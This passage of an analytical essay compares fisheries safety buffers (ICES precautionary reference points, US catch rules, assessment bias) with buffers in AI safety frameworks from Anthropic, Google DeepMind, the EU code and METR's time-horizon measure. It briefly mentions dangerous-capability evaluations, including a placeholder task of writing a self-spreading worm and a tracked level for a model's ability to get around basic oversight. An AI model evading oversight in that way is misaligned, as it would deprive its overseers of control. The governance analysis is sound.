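Objection 5 is the most fundamental because the definition itself depends on value judgements. To say that benefits outweigh instability, someone has to weigh cheaper medical care for some people against lost jobs or weaker privacy for others. The planned research includes expert scoring, which would make the weighing more systematic but still leave it to a small group.

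Thomä thinks the main difference from planetary boundaries is that Silicon Boundaries can move. In the Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's *AI could push society past points of no return, new research warns* (2026), the press release for the report, he contrasts them with the "relatively clear physical thresholds" of 1.5 and 2 degrees for the climate. That wording makes the climate limits sound firmer than they are. Rockström and colleagues described the 2-degree limit as a mixture of projected damage, judgements about what is acceptable, and what politicians considered realistic.

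His point about movement is still useful. Regulation, better digital literacy and stronger institutions can push a social limit further away, and neglect can bring it closer. An ice sheet, by contrast, melts at the same temperature however governments prepare. A limit that depends on a society's defences needs new estimates whenever those defences change, even if the technology stays the same.

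## Fish stock limits: a buffer calculated from measurement error

Fisheries scientists also have to avoid crossing a limit they can't observe, but unlike the planetary boundaries researchers, they attach a probability to their buffer. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), an intergovernmental science body, advises governments on how much fish to take from the north-east Atlantic. For each well-studied stock (a fish population managed as a unit), ICES estimates a limit and uses a formula to calculate how far above it to set a precautionary level.

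The control variable is the spawning stock, the total weight of mature fish. The limit, written Blim, is the spawning stock below which a shortage of parents starts to reduce the number of young fish joining the stock each year. Above Blim, that number depends mostly on factors such as food and water temperature. To find Blim, scientists plot the number of young fish against the spawning stock and look for the bend where the number starts to fall. Where they find none, they often use the lowest spawning stock on record, according to Albertsen, Bartolino and colleagues (2022), in *Workshop on ICES reference points (WKREF1)*.

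### From the limit to the precautionary line

Nobody can count the fish, so scientists estimate the spawning stock from catches, research surveys and a population model. The errors tend to be proportional to the size of the stock, which makes a log scale convenient. If B is the true spawning stock and E is the estimate, then

ln E = ln B + error,

where the error follows a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ. A σ of 0.2 means that about two-thirds of estimates fall within a factor of 1.22 of the truth.

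Without other information about the size of the stock, the chance that it is below the limit is

P(B < Blim) = Φ((ln Blim − ln E) / σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve to the left of z. If the estimate is exactly at the limit, z is zero and the chance is 50%, because the estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. A manager who waits for the estimate to fall to Blim will therefore act too late about half the time.

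ICES wants that chance to be no more than 5%. Five percent of a bell curve lies more than 1.645 standard deviations below the centre, so ln E has to exceed ln Blim by 1.645σ. Converting back from logarithms gives the precautionary line, Bpa:

Bpa = Blim × exp(1.645σ).

*Bpa from Blim*, Magnusson's documentation for fisheries software, gives this formula and attributes it to ICES's 2017 technical guidelines. In the formula, σ is the standard error of the log of the spawning stock in the last year of the assessment.

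For a limit (Blim) of 100,000 tonnes and a σ of 0.2, the line (Bpa) is at about 139,000 tonnes. A stock estimated at 120,000 tonnes has an 18% chance of being below the limit. If σ is 0.3, the line rises to 164,000 tonnes. Albertsen and colleagues report that Bpa is typically 1.4 times Blim, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.2.

For most stocks, Bpa is also the point below which ICES advises less fishing. The advised fishing rate falls in proportion to the stock, so at half of Bpa it is half the target rate. A small error near Bpa therefore changes the advice only slightly, whereas crossing a capability threshold usually switches a whole set of safeguards on or off.

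Governments can still set quotas above the scientific advice. Norway's Institute of Marine Research (2025) reported that managers had done so for north-east Arctic cod in 2025, and that the stock was between Blim and Bpa and still declining. It warned that exceeding the advice again would raise the risk of the stock falling below Blim.

### Choosing the risk first

ICES's formula has the 5% built in. In the United States, managers choose the probability themselves, and the catch limit follows from it.

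American scientists first estimate the overfishing limit, the catch that would result from fishing the current stock at the highest permitted rate. As with Blim, a catch set exactly at this estimate has about even odds of being too high. The law therefore requires a lower figure, the acceptable biological catch, and the gap must reflect the estimate's uncertainty. For stocks with good data, a regional fishery council chooses the probability of overfishing it will accept, known as P*. Its scientific committee then calculates the acceptable biological catch, and the council can't set a quota above it.

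If the error again follows a bell curve on a log scale, the calculation is

acceptable catch = overfishing limit × exp(z × σ),

where z is the point on the standard bell curve with a share P* to its left. It is negative whenever P* is below 50%. For an overfishing limit of 100,000 tonnes, the formula gives these catches:

| Accepted probability of overfishing | Catch if σ = 0.3 (tonnes) | Catch if σ = 0.6 (tonnes) |
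|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 45% | 96,300 | 92,700 |
| 40% | 92,700 | 85,900 |
| 25% | 81,700 | 66,700 |
| 5% | 61,000 | 37,300 |

This separates the value judgement from the statistics. The council chooses the row by deciding how much risk of overfishing to accept, which depends on what people want from the fishery. The column depends on how well scientists know the stock, which is a factual question. Someone who thinks the quota is too low has to say whether the council is too cautious or the scientists have overstated their error. This method also rewards better science, because a smaller σ allows a larger catch at the same risk.

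New Zealand sets a lower maximum probability for more serious harm. When its scientists test a harvest strategy in simulation, the chance of breaching the "soft" limit, which triggers a rebuilding plan, must not exceed 10%. For the "hard" limit, at which managers consider closing the fishery, the maximum is 2%.

All of these rules need a good value for σ, and that is harder to get than the formulas suggest.

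### When σ is too small

Scientists calculate the uncertainty of a stock assessment by assuming that their model is right, so the result leaves out how much the estimate would have changed if they had built the model differently. Ralston and colleagues (2011) therefore measured two kinds of error for stocks on the US west coast, the error calculated within a single assessment and the variation between successive assessments of the same stock.

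*Stock assessment models overstate sustainability of the world's fisheries* (Edgar, Bates and colleagues, 2024) made a similar comparison for 230 stocks around the world. It compared 756 estimates, each made for what was then the latest year, with the most recent assessment's figure for the same year. The newer figure should usually be better, because it draws on more years of data. From one assessment to the next, the estimate for a given year changed by a factor of 1.4 on average. For Pacific cod in the Gulf of Alaska, whose revisions were about typical, the changes greatly exceeded the individual models' reported uncertainty.

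Edgar and colleagues' results allow a rough check on σ. They measured each stock relative to its historical maximum, and half of the old estimates were between 0.90 and 1.32 times the newer ones. If that range is the middle half of a bell curve on a log scale, σ is about 0.28, higher than the 0.2 behind the usual multiplier of 1.4. The bell curve also understates the frequency of large overestimates, which the buffer exists to guard against. A curve of that width would put fewer than 2% of the old estimates at more than double the newer ones, but the actual share was 8.5%.

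Some of the choices that produce a catch limit are not included in σ. The Pelagic Advisory Council's *MIRIA preparatory meeting statement* (2026), from a body that represents stakeholders in European fisheries, describes a dispute over mackerel, a stock that was below Blim. To forecast the stock, scientists had to assume how many young fish would join it. The expert group based its assumption on the years from 2014 onwards, which led to an advised catch of 299,010 tonnes for 2026. The group that drafts the final advice used the years from 2017 onwards, when fewer young fish joined the stock, and the figure fell to 174,357 tonnes.

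That is a 42% cut, larger than the cut from lowering the accepted risk from 50% to 5% at σ = 0.3. The drafters relied on a new ICES guideline, which calls for the most plausible low-productivity scenario when a stock is below its limit. The expert group thought its own period already met the guideline and had found no scientific reason to change it. The Pelagic Advisory Council accepted the final number but objected that the drafters had overruled the experts. The choice between the two sets of years was therefore partly a judgement about how cautious to be.

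### When the errors point the same way

The formula assumes that overestimates and underestimates are equally common. That assumption failed most famously before the collapse of northern cod off Newfoundland and Labrador. During the 1980s, Canadian scientists relied heavily on the catch rates of commercial trawlers to estimate the size of the stock. These rates stayed high while the stock shrank, because the remaining cod gathered in dense groups and the fleet was good at finding them. Quotas based on these overestimates let the fleet catch a much larger share of the fish than managers intended. Canada closed the fishery in July 1992, and tens of thousands of people lost their jobs.

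Researchers still disagree about how much unusually cold water contributed to the collapse. But more trawler data of the same kind would have made the estimates look more precise without correcting them.

Piet and Rice (2004), in *Performance of precautionary reference points in providing management advice on North Sea fish stocks*, checked past advice for 17 stocks against what scientists later believed about them. Advice that used Bpa alone was right about 62% of the time. In 26% of cases, the stock was actually below Bpa but the advice allowed fishing to continue or increase, and in 12% the advice was to cut fishing when the stock was above Bpa. The first error was more common partly because more stocks were below Bpa than above it, but the advice was also wrong more often for stocks below Bpa (43%) than for those above it (30%). These errors concern Bpa rather than Blim, so they don't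 directly test the promised 5%. But when the advice missed a depleted stock, managers raised the quota by 10% on average.

Edgar and colleagues found a similar bias on a larger scale. The original assessments had overestimated 152 of the 230 stocks, or 66%, and the average overestimate across all stocks was 11.5%. With 14 years of hindsight, scientists had typically halved their estimates for collapsed stocks, those below 10% of their historical maximum, and raised their estimates for healthy stocks by 23%. The models had therefore overestimated the stocks that most needed protection. They also tended to show depleted stocks starting to recover, but these "phantom recoveries" disappeared in later assessments.

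Edgar and colleagues calculate that, if past biases persist, 24 of the 230 stocks have collapsed, rather than the 13 in current assessments. The figure of 24 is a projection, since nobody has yet made the later assessments needed to confirm it.

This comparison may be biased. A stock may be classed as depleted partly because its newest estimate happens to be too low, which would by itself make the older estimates look too high. Edgar and colleagues got similar results when they classified stocks by their state five years before the final assessment year. This reduces the possible bias but doesn't eliminate it if the error in an assessment runs through its whole history. *Taking stock of global fisheries* (Froese and Pauly, 2024), a commentary that *Science* published with the study, supported its findings.

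Even a modest bias uses up much of the buffer. The earlier example had a limit of 100,000 tonnes, a σ of 0.2 and a line at 139,000 tonnes. If every estimate is 11.5% too high, a stock estimated to be exactly at the line is probably around 125,000 tonnes, and its chance of being below the limit is 14% instead of 5%. If the estimates are double the true size, as those for collapsed stocks later turned out to be, the stock is almost certainly below the limit.

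Better precision makes the problem worse if the bias remains. Suppose that more surveys reduce σ from 0.2 to 0.1. The formula then lowers the line to 118,000 tonnes, and with the same 11.5% bias, the chance of being below the limit rises to 29%. The larger buffer was meant for random error but also offset some of the bias, and the extra surveys shrank it.

In principle the correction is simple. If estimates run too high by a factor b, the line should be

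Bpa = Blim × b × exp(1.645σ),

or 155,000 tonnes in the example. The difficulty is that b becomes visible only years later and differs from stock to stock. Edgar and colleagues recommend that scientists assessing overfished stocks take account of past bias, since it probably persists. They also want an independent "red team" to look for pessimistic scenarios, and surveys that don't depend on the fishing fleet.

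### When the limit is wrong

The ICES formula treats Blim as exact, although it is itself an estimate. Mikael van Deurs, who contributed to the report by Albertsen and colleagues, had tested ways of estimating Blim with simulations and data from 51 stocks of small fish such as herring. The estimate varied with the length of the data record and with whether the stock had been growing or shrinking. In four stocks, the choice of method affected the estimate more than anything else. Van Deurs proposed resampling the data many times to measure how much the estimate varies, and publishing that spread.

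The buffer could also include such a spread, using the same square-root rule as for an AI model and its true limit. If the limit in the example has an independent log-scale error of 0.3, the line moves from 139,000 to 181,000 tonnes. A stock estimated at the old line would then have an 18% chance of being below the true limit.

For many stocks, Blim may also be too low. Across 69 stocks, Albertsen and colleagues found that Blim ranged from 1.3% to 38% of the estimated unfished spawning stock, and about half the values were under 10%. New Zealand's hard limit is never below 10%. Some fish populations also have a tipping point below which individuals reproduce less successfully, which causes further decline. Albertsen and colleagues cite research that places this point at 15–25% of the unfished stock. A precautionary line set 40% above a limit of 10% is only 14%, so a stock could pass the tipping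 point while still above that line.

A low limit can reduce catches as well as put the stock at risk. Albertsen and colleagues describe simulations of nearly 70 stocks in which the true relationship between parents and young differed from what ICES had assumed. Of the general approaches they compared, the ICES rule gave the lowest long-term catches and the highest risk of falling below the limits. Low values of Blim and high target fishing rates both contributed. They recommended setting Blim at a plausible share of the unfished stock, for example 10–25%, unless the data show a clear bend. A follow-up workshop raised concerns about simplifying the rules in this way (ICES 2024). A later one, *Workshop on the calculation and evaluation of new reference point*, recommended that Blim always lie above the tipping point, if there is one and scientists can estimate it.

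## Safety buffers written into company policies and the EU code

Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's AI policies and the EU's code of practice each include a safety buffer. Fisheries scientists can calculate a buffer when they know the error in a stock estimate and the risk that managers will accept, but the AI buffers were written without equivalent figures. Anthropic started with a fixed multiple and later dropped it. Google DeepMind uses an early warning line, and the EU code requires a margin but lets the developer choose its size.

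### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, measured its safety buffer in effective compute, which is roughly the amount of computing a developer would have needed to train a given model without improvements in training methods. If better methods let a developer use 10^25 operations to match a model that used to take 3 × 10^25, the new model's effective compute is 3 × 10^25. Anthropic planned to track effective compute through general measures of performance, such as how well a model predicts unseen text.

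Anthropic promised to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It would also test every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. It aimed for a sixfold buffer, meaning that the tests should trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute a model would need to reach the capability threshold.

Let L be the effective compute at the threshold. In the worst case, a model is just below L/6 at one test, so nothing triggers, and the next test comes only after it has grown fourfold, to 4 × L/6 = 0.67L. The headroom left at that point is

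6 / 4 = 1.5.

For a model in training, a factor of 1.5 means 50% more compute. If a run took 60 days at a steady pace to reach the test, it would reach the threshold 30 days later. Anthropic intended training to continue during testing, so the testers would have had those 30 days to work. The next version of the policy set a target of about a month for a full assessment, which would have taken all of that time.

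The same factor of 1.5 also has to cover any mistake in placing the trigger. If the tests triggered only at L/4, for example because of poor elicitation, a model could already be at the threshold when a test caught it. Mistakes of this size are easy to make. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., December 2023) estimated how much extra training compute would match the gains from techniques applied after training, such as better prompting and tool use. Most of the techniques surveyed were worth more than a fivefold increase, and some more than twentyfold. Anthropic's testers were supposed to use the best techniques they knew, so only later discoveries would reduce the buffer, but a single good one could use up most of it.

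The headroom also runs out sooner when progress speeds up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, gives a ninefold increase in effective compute per year as an example of a normal pace of progress. At that rate, headroom of a factor of 1.5 lasts about ten weeks. At double the pace (81-fold a year), it lasts about five.

For the risk of models acting autonomously, Anthropic implemented the buffer as a threshold on a set of test tasks. It listed five placeholder tasks that should each take an expert two to eight hours, such as writing a simple worm that spreads to undefended machines. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it reached the warning threshold if it passed at least half of the tasks. Anthropic described 50% as a conservative way to implement the buffer, but gave no data linking half of the tasks to a sixth of the compute.

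This pass mark was also noisy. Anthropic thought a 10% success rate on a task was worrying, because someone could probably raise it easily. If a model has exactly that rate on all five tasks and every attempt is independent, it has a 65% chance of passing each task and a 77% chance of passing at least three, so the tests would miss it nearly a quarter of the time.

Anthropic's only stated reason for choosing a sixfold buffer in effective compute was that it was larger than the fourfold interval between tests. The buffer was therefore large enough to cover that interval if the test thresholds were set at the right level, but nobody had measured whether they were.

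If the tests triggered a warning before the stronger security was ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. Training would stay paused until the security was in place, unless Anthropic concluded that the tests were too conservative. In that case, it could write new tests, update the policy and resume training. If the model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would lock down its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and consider deleting them.

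### From a multiple to an argument

A year later, Anthropic reported that it had fallen short of its policy in several small ways. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques. In one domain, it had not explicitly designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer. It could not confidently predict how far away a threshold was, so it had relied on observation and rough forecasts. It judged the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions later.

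The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the fourfold testing interval and dropped the sixfold buffer. It required Anthropic to make the case that a model was "sufficiently far" below each threshold that it was unlikely to reach it without surprising advances in widely accessible techniques. Testers also had to forecast how much the results would rise before the next round of testing because of further training and better elicitation. Anthropic called these forecasts informal and hoped to improve them enough to rely on them for judgements about risk.

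| Version of Anthropic's policy | When an assessment is due | Required distance from the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Every 4x in effective compute, and every three months | 6x in effective compute |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | At 4x in effective compute, or after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation | "Sufficiently far", supported by informal forecasts |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | A Risk Report every three to six months, plus a separate analysis when a significantly more capable model comes out | None stated |

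Anthropic said it dropped the figure because the science of evaluations was too immature to determine the buffer's size precisely. The science is immature, but that doesn't justify dropping the figure. Under the ICES formula, a larger error makes the buffer larger, so a developer that doubted its sixfold buffer could have moved to tenfold and accepted more false alarms.

The second version did, however, require Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed a threshold if the company could not show that the model was far enough below it. This rule is arguably better than a multiple that nobody can measure, provided the company is strict about what evidence it accepts. The final decision lay with the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy.

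The same update shows how small a sixfold buffer is compared with the uncertainty about the true limit. Anthropic decided that the level of autonomy set as a threshold in its first policy would not require the stronger safeguards, and demoted it to a "checkpoint" that prompts further investigation. The buffer had been measured from a threshold that Anthropic came to think was too low.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in effect from February 2026, states that the company cannot give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a risk threshold. Version 3.4 has the same wording. Both versions still name capability thresholds, but the central requirement is now a strong argument that the risk is low. Anthropic recommends this requirement for the whole industry and does not promise to follow it alone.

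Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite. It had found its thresholds "far more ambiguous" than expected. Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had crossed it. It had applied the relevant safeguards as a precaution, but its uncertainty made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act. It also thought that one company might be unable to put the strongest safeguards in place alone, and that it would fall behind if it paused while others continued.

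The first of these reasons directly affects how useful the buffer is. A warning line is useful if crossing it prompts the developer to prepare and a later test shows whether the model has reached the threshold itself. Anthropic's models crossed the warning line, but the later tests didn't settle whether they had reached the threshold. A wider buffer would have given an earlier warning but would not have helped Anthropic recognise the threshold.

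In version 3.4, Anthropic writes alongside its threshold for automated research that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds, which would trigger less demanding safeguards. Such thresholds could bring back a buffer, but Anthropic has not added any.

### Whether Anthropic weakened its commitments

Williams and Freund, two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), wrote the most detailed outside assessment, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They said that their first reaction was rather negative, but that their view became more positive as they studied the changes.

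Williams and Freund were most concerned that version 3.0 removed the language implying a pause. Anthropic had described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied pausing if the safeguards weren't ready. Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking an explicit promise would have attracted far more scrutiny than admitting to high risk in a published report.

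They also found that Anthropic had weakened its future security commitments. Anthropic had required that more capable models be protected against state-level attackers stealing their weights, but it changed this requirement to a recommendation to the industry. It did not lower any safeguards already in place.

Williams and Freund were more sympathetic for two reasons. The old promise was never absolute, since a footnote in the second version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Crossing a threshold would also have been very expensive, which gave the company an incentive not to declare that it had done so. They concluded that it is better to be honest about constraints than to retain commitments that a company won't follow in practice. They welcomed the Risk Reports, in which Anthropic assesses the overall danger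 from its models, including some that it uses only internally. But Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and independent review is mandatory only in narrow circumstances.

The charge that Anthropic weakened its policy is fair for future commitments and for the buffer, but Anthropic removed the buffer in October 2024, sixteen months before the version that caused the controversy. The loss matters even though the sixfold figure was not based on measurement, because Anthropic could compare its tests with that figure, find that they fell short and say so publicly. It is much harder to show that a company is not "sufficiently far" from a threshold, or that its argument was not quite strong enough.

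The incentive that Williams and Freund describe would also affect any numerical buffer. A buffer makes expensive safeguards due sooner, and the company that pays for them also designs the tests. The American fisheries rules partly avoid this problem by leaving the calculation to a scientific committee.

### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds critical capability levels. Its safety buffer is the distance between each level and an alert threshold set somewhat below it. In the first version of its framework, from May 2024, the company aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning, with the buffer covering the gap between tests. Anthropic's entire buffer at the time was the same size as Google DeepMind's testing interval, which suggests that evidence only loosely constrained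 either choice.

The framework no longer contains these multiples. An alert threshold is now supposed to show when a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. This implies a minimum size for the buffer:

buffer = progress per month × months until the next assessment + allowance for test error.

If scores on a set of hacking challenges rise by 5 points a month and the next assessment is four months away, the alert threshold should be at least 20 points below the critical level, plus a margin for error. Google DeepMind gives no values for the rate of improvement, the time between assessments or the margin for error. Version 3.1 of its framework, from April 2026, describes alert thresholds as "marginally earlier" than the critical levels. The company may base the alert thresholds on test results, expert assessments and other information.

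The time between assessments can also vary. Google DeepMind does a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, and repeats it for later versions only if they are materially more capable in a way that could undermine its case for safety. If progress is too fast for the existing buffer, it may test more often or move the alert threshold.

Several Gemini models have reached an alert threshold. In May 2025, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) reported that the model had passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks and that a revision within the next few months might reach the critical level. Google sped up its work on safeguards in response. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think then met the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Gemini 3 Pro met the one for cyberattacks. The Gemini 3.1 Pro model card, excerpted by ConductAtlas,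 a site that tracks such documents, reports that the model has stronger cyber capabilities than Gemini 3 Pro. It also reports that the model is past the alert threshold but still below the critical level, and that safeguards continue.

A model first reached the cyber alert threshold in spring 2025, and a clearly better model early the next year was still below the critical level. This could mean that the alert threshold was set cautiously, which is reasonable. It could also be because the critical level is defined almost circularly, so a model can improve for a long time without clearly reaching it. Once a model has passed the alert threshold, there is no further threshold to show that its successor is closer to the critical level.

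When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind prepares a response plan, which usually means applying safeguards. If the company judges the risk acceptable and the model still far from the critical level, the plan may include updating the alert threshold. Anthropic's first policy similarly allowed the company to replace tests that had proved too conservative.

Such a rule makes sense because if a model reaches the alarm threshold and turns out to be far from dangerous, the threshold was probably set too low. But the people who revise the threshold already know which model has crossed it and what safeguards would cost. ICES also revises its precautionary thresholds, but it recalculates them with a published formula, so outsiders can check whether a new threshold follows from new data. Google DeepMind may well have been right to revise its threshold for biological and similar weapons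 before it assessed Gemini 3 Pro, but outsiders have no comparable way to check.

Version 3.1 also introduced tracked capability levels, which are lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. So far they cover two areas, weapons and a model's ability to understand its situation and get around basic oversight. A model reaches the level for the second area if Google DeepMind "cannot rule out" that it could significantly undermine human control, so the company has to act even when it is uncertain. The tracked levels catch smaller dangers earlier, but the framework gives them no buffer because they don't have alert thresholds of their own.

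The first critical level for AI research leaves little room for a buffer because it can be observed only after it has been reached. A model reaches this level if it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has become substantially faster than its historical rate. An alert therefore has to rely on earlier signs, such as how much of the research process is already automated. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research from end to end, but found that AI was automating some components of the work while humans remained involved.

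Google can also limit who gets a model while the evidence is unclear. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported in September that Google was withholding Argon from the public for now. A restricted release is another kind of buffer, since fewer people can misuse the model if the company has underestimated its danger.

An outside review of the April update, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considered it an improvement, particularly because of the tracked levels and stronger security, but found that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. That is especially true of the buffer. Google DeepMind studied past attacks to set its critical level for cyber, but its framework includes no measurement for deriving the distance between that level and the alert threshold.

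### The safety margin in the EU code

The European Commission published the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models, those that the AI Act classes as posing systemic risk. Signatories must decide whether a model's risks are acceptable before they go ahead with developing or releasing it, and they must include a safety margin in that decision.

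The margin must account for three kinds of uncertainty. The first concerns the sources of risk, which can change after the assessment, for example when a model's capabilities improve. The second concerns the assessment itself, for which the code gives the examples of poor elicitation and the historical accuracy of similar assessments. The third concerns the safeguards, which someone may circumvent or switch off.

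The EU margin covers more than either company's buffer because it applies to the risk that remains after safeguards, while Anthropic's sixfold multiple and Google DeepMind's alert thresholds deal only with how capable a model is. Errors in estimating capability and safeguards can compound. Suppose a developer estimates a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous capability and a 5% chance that its safeguards would fail against a serious attempt. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 0.5%. If the true probabilities are each twice the estimate, the chance of both is 2%, four times as high.

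The code requires a margin that is "appropriate" for the risk but doesn't prescribe its size. The developer has to explain and justify how it decides what is acceptable, so two signatories could choose very different margins for similar models and both claim to comply. A single number for every risk would make little sense, since margins for cyberattacks and biological weapons would be on different scales. But the drafters could have asked for a stated probability that the true risk exceeds the acceptable level, as ICES does with its 5%, and left each developer to work out the margin from that.

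The reference to historical accuracy is the most promising part because developers can measure that accuracy. A company could retest its older models with current elicitation techniques and record how far the original results fell short of the new ones. Edgar and colleagues made a similar comparison for fish stocks.

A company has few past models to learn from when it sets a safety margin. Suppose it chooses a margin and finds that the errors in 12 earlier assessments all stayed within it. If those errors are independent and typical of future ones, the company can say with 95% confidence only that the chance of exceeding the margin is below 22%. It would need 59 such assessments to lower that figure to 5%. Companies could reach that number sooner by pooling their records, but models and tests change so quickly that older results may not predict future errors well.

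Company policies already include some of the considerations in the code. Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, compared the code's safety and security measures with existing industry practice. In version 3.1 of its framework, Google DeepMind lists capability improvements after an assessment and the circumvention of safeguards as factors it could consider when judging the remaining risk, in wording very close to the code's. It does not specify the size of any safety margin for these factors.

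Signing the code is voluntary, but developers must meet the AI Act's obligations whether or not they sign. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, while other developers have to show this some other way. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI signed in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

The Act's obligations for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand information and evaluate models, and the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

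Because of these powers, the EU margin is the only one of the three that a regulator oversees. Signatories send their frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, which can therefore question a margin that the public never sees. However, the AI Office has no set figure to enforce, so to challenge a margin it would have to argue that the developer's reasoning was inadequate, and it would need the technical expertise to win that argument.

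### California's law and the Berkeley recommendations

California's Senate Bill 53 does not require a safety margin. It applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. These developers must publish a framework that covers thresholds for catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A developer that breaks the law, for instance by failing to follow its own published framework, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its justification within 30 days. This requirement could discourage a company from quietly moving a threshold, but only if the threshold is in the document the law covers. Anthropic,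 for example, meets its legal obligations through a separate compliance framework.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Deepika Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, explicitly advises anyone setting a threshold to leave an adequate margin of safety for uncertainty about both the risk and the safeguards, but leaves the size of the margin to them. It also recommends estimating the likelihood and severity of harm, comparing the risk with a suitable baseline, and involving a wide range of people in deciding what is intolerable. These steps would supply some of the inputs to the ICES calculation, including how much risk is acceptable.

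## How precisely capability can be measured: METR's time horizons

The size of a safety buffer depends on how much test results differ from a model's real ability. METR's time horizon, probably the most widely cited measure of AI capability, is a good case study because METR publishes its data and has analysed its own errors in detail.

A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours, since AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

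### From human times to a horizon

The test suite METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. For most tasks, METR pays professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If nobody attempted or completed a task, a researcher usually estimates the time. The professionals start without any background in the project, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours.

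METR then adjusts the model's tools and software on a small group of practice tasks and runs the model six times on each task in the main suite. Each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The probability is one half when t equals h, and it follows an S-shaped logistic curve when plotted against the logarithm of t. The 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β), is always shorter than h.

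For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, the 50% horizon h is 12 hours and the 80% horizon is only about 70 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6. The curve is shallow, since doubling the task length from 12 to 24 hours lowers the predicted success rate only from 50% to 40%. A small error in the success rate therefore becomes a large error in the horizon. Near the midpoint, an extra 5 percentage points of success lengthens the horizon by 40%.

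METR calculates a confidence interval by resampling, as its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes. It groups similar tasks into about 80 families and draws a new set of families at random, so that some appear twice and others not at all. It does the same with the tasks in each family and the attempts at each task, then fits the curve again. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

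*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally. The interval extends a factor of 2.3 below that figure and a factor of 5.5 above it. A typical fish stock estimate, with a σ of 0.2, has a 95% range of about a factor of 1.5 in each direction.

The upper side of the error matters most for safety. Suppose a policy used the time horizon as its control variable, and the upper half of the error followed a bell curve on a log scale. To limit to 5% the chance that a model measured at the trigger had already passed the threshold, the developer would have to set the trigger at just under a quarter of the threshold. That gap is about two doublings, or seven to eight months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months or slightly faster, as it has recently.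 It would cover only random error, not bias, progress between tests or doubt about where harm begins.

### Few tasks and a noisy yardstick

Running the same tasks more often would not narrow the interval much. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. For most of these tasks, a seventh run would give the same result as the first six. Adding new tasks narrows the interval more. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes an expansion of the suite that raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, this lowered the upper end of the interval from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate.

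The estimate also depends on choices in the analysis, which the interval leaves out. METR reran the calculation for Opus 4.6 under several alternatives:

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| All results on tasks under 15 minutes changed to successes | about 9 h |
| Correction for noise in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
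| Private tasks only, with the noise correction | 5 h 20 min |

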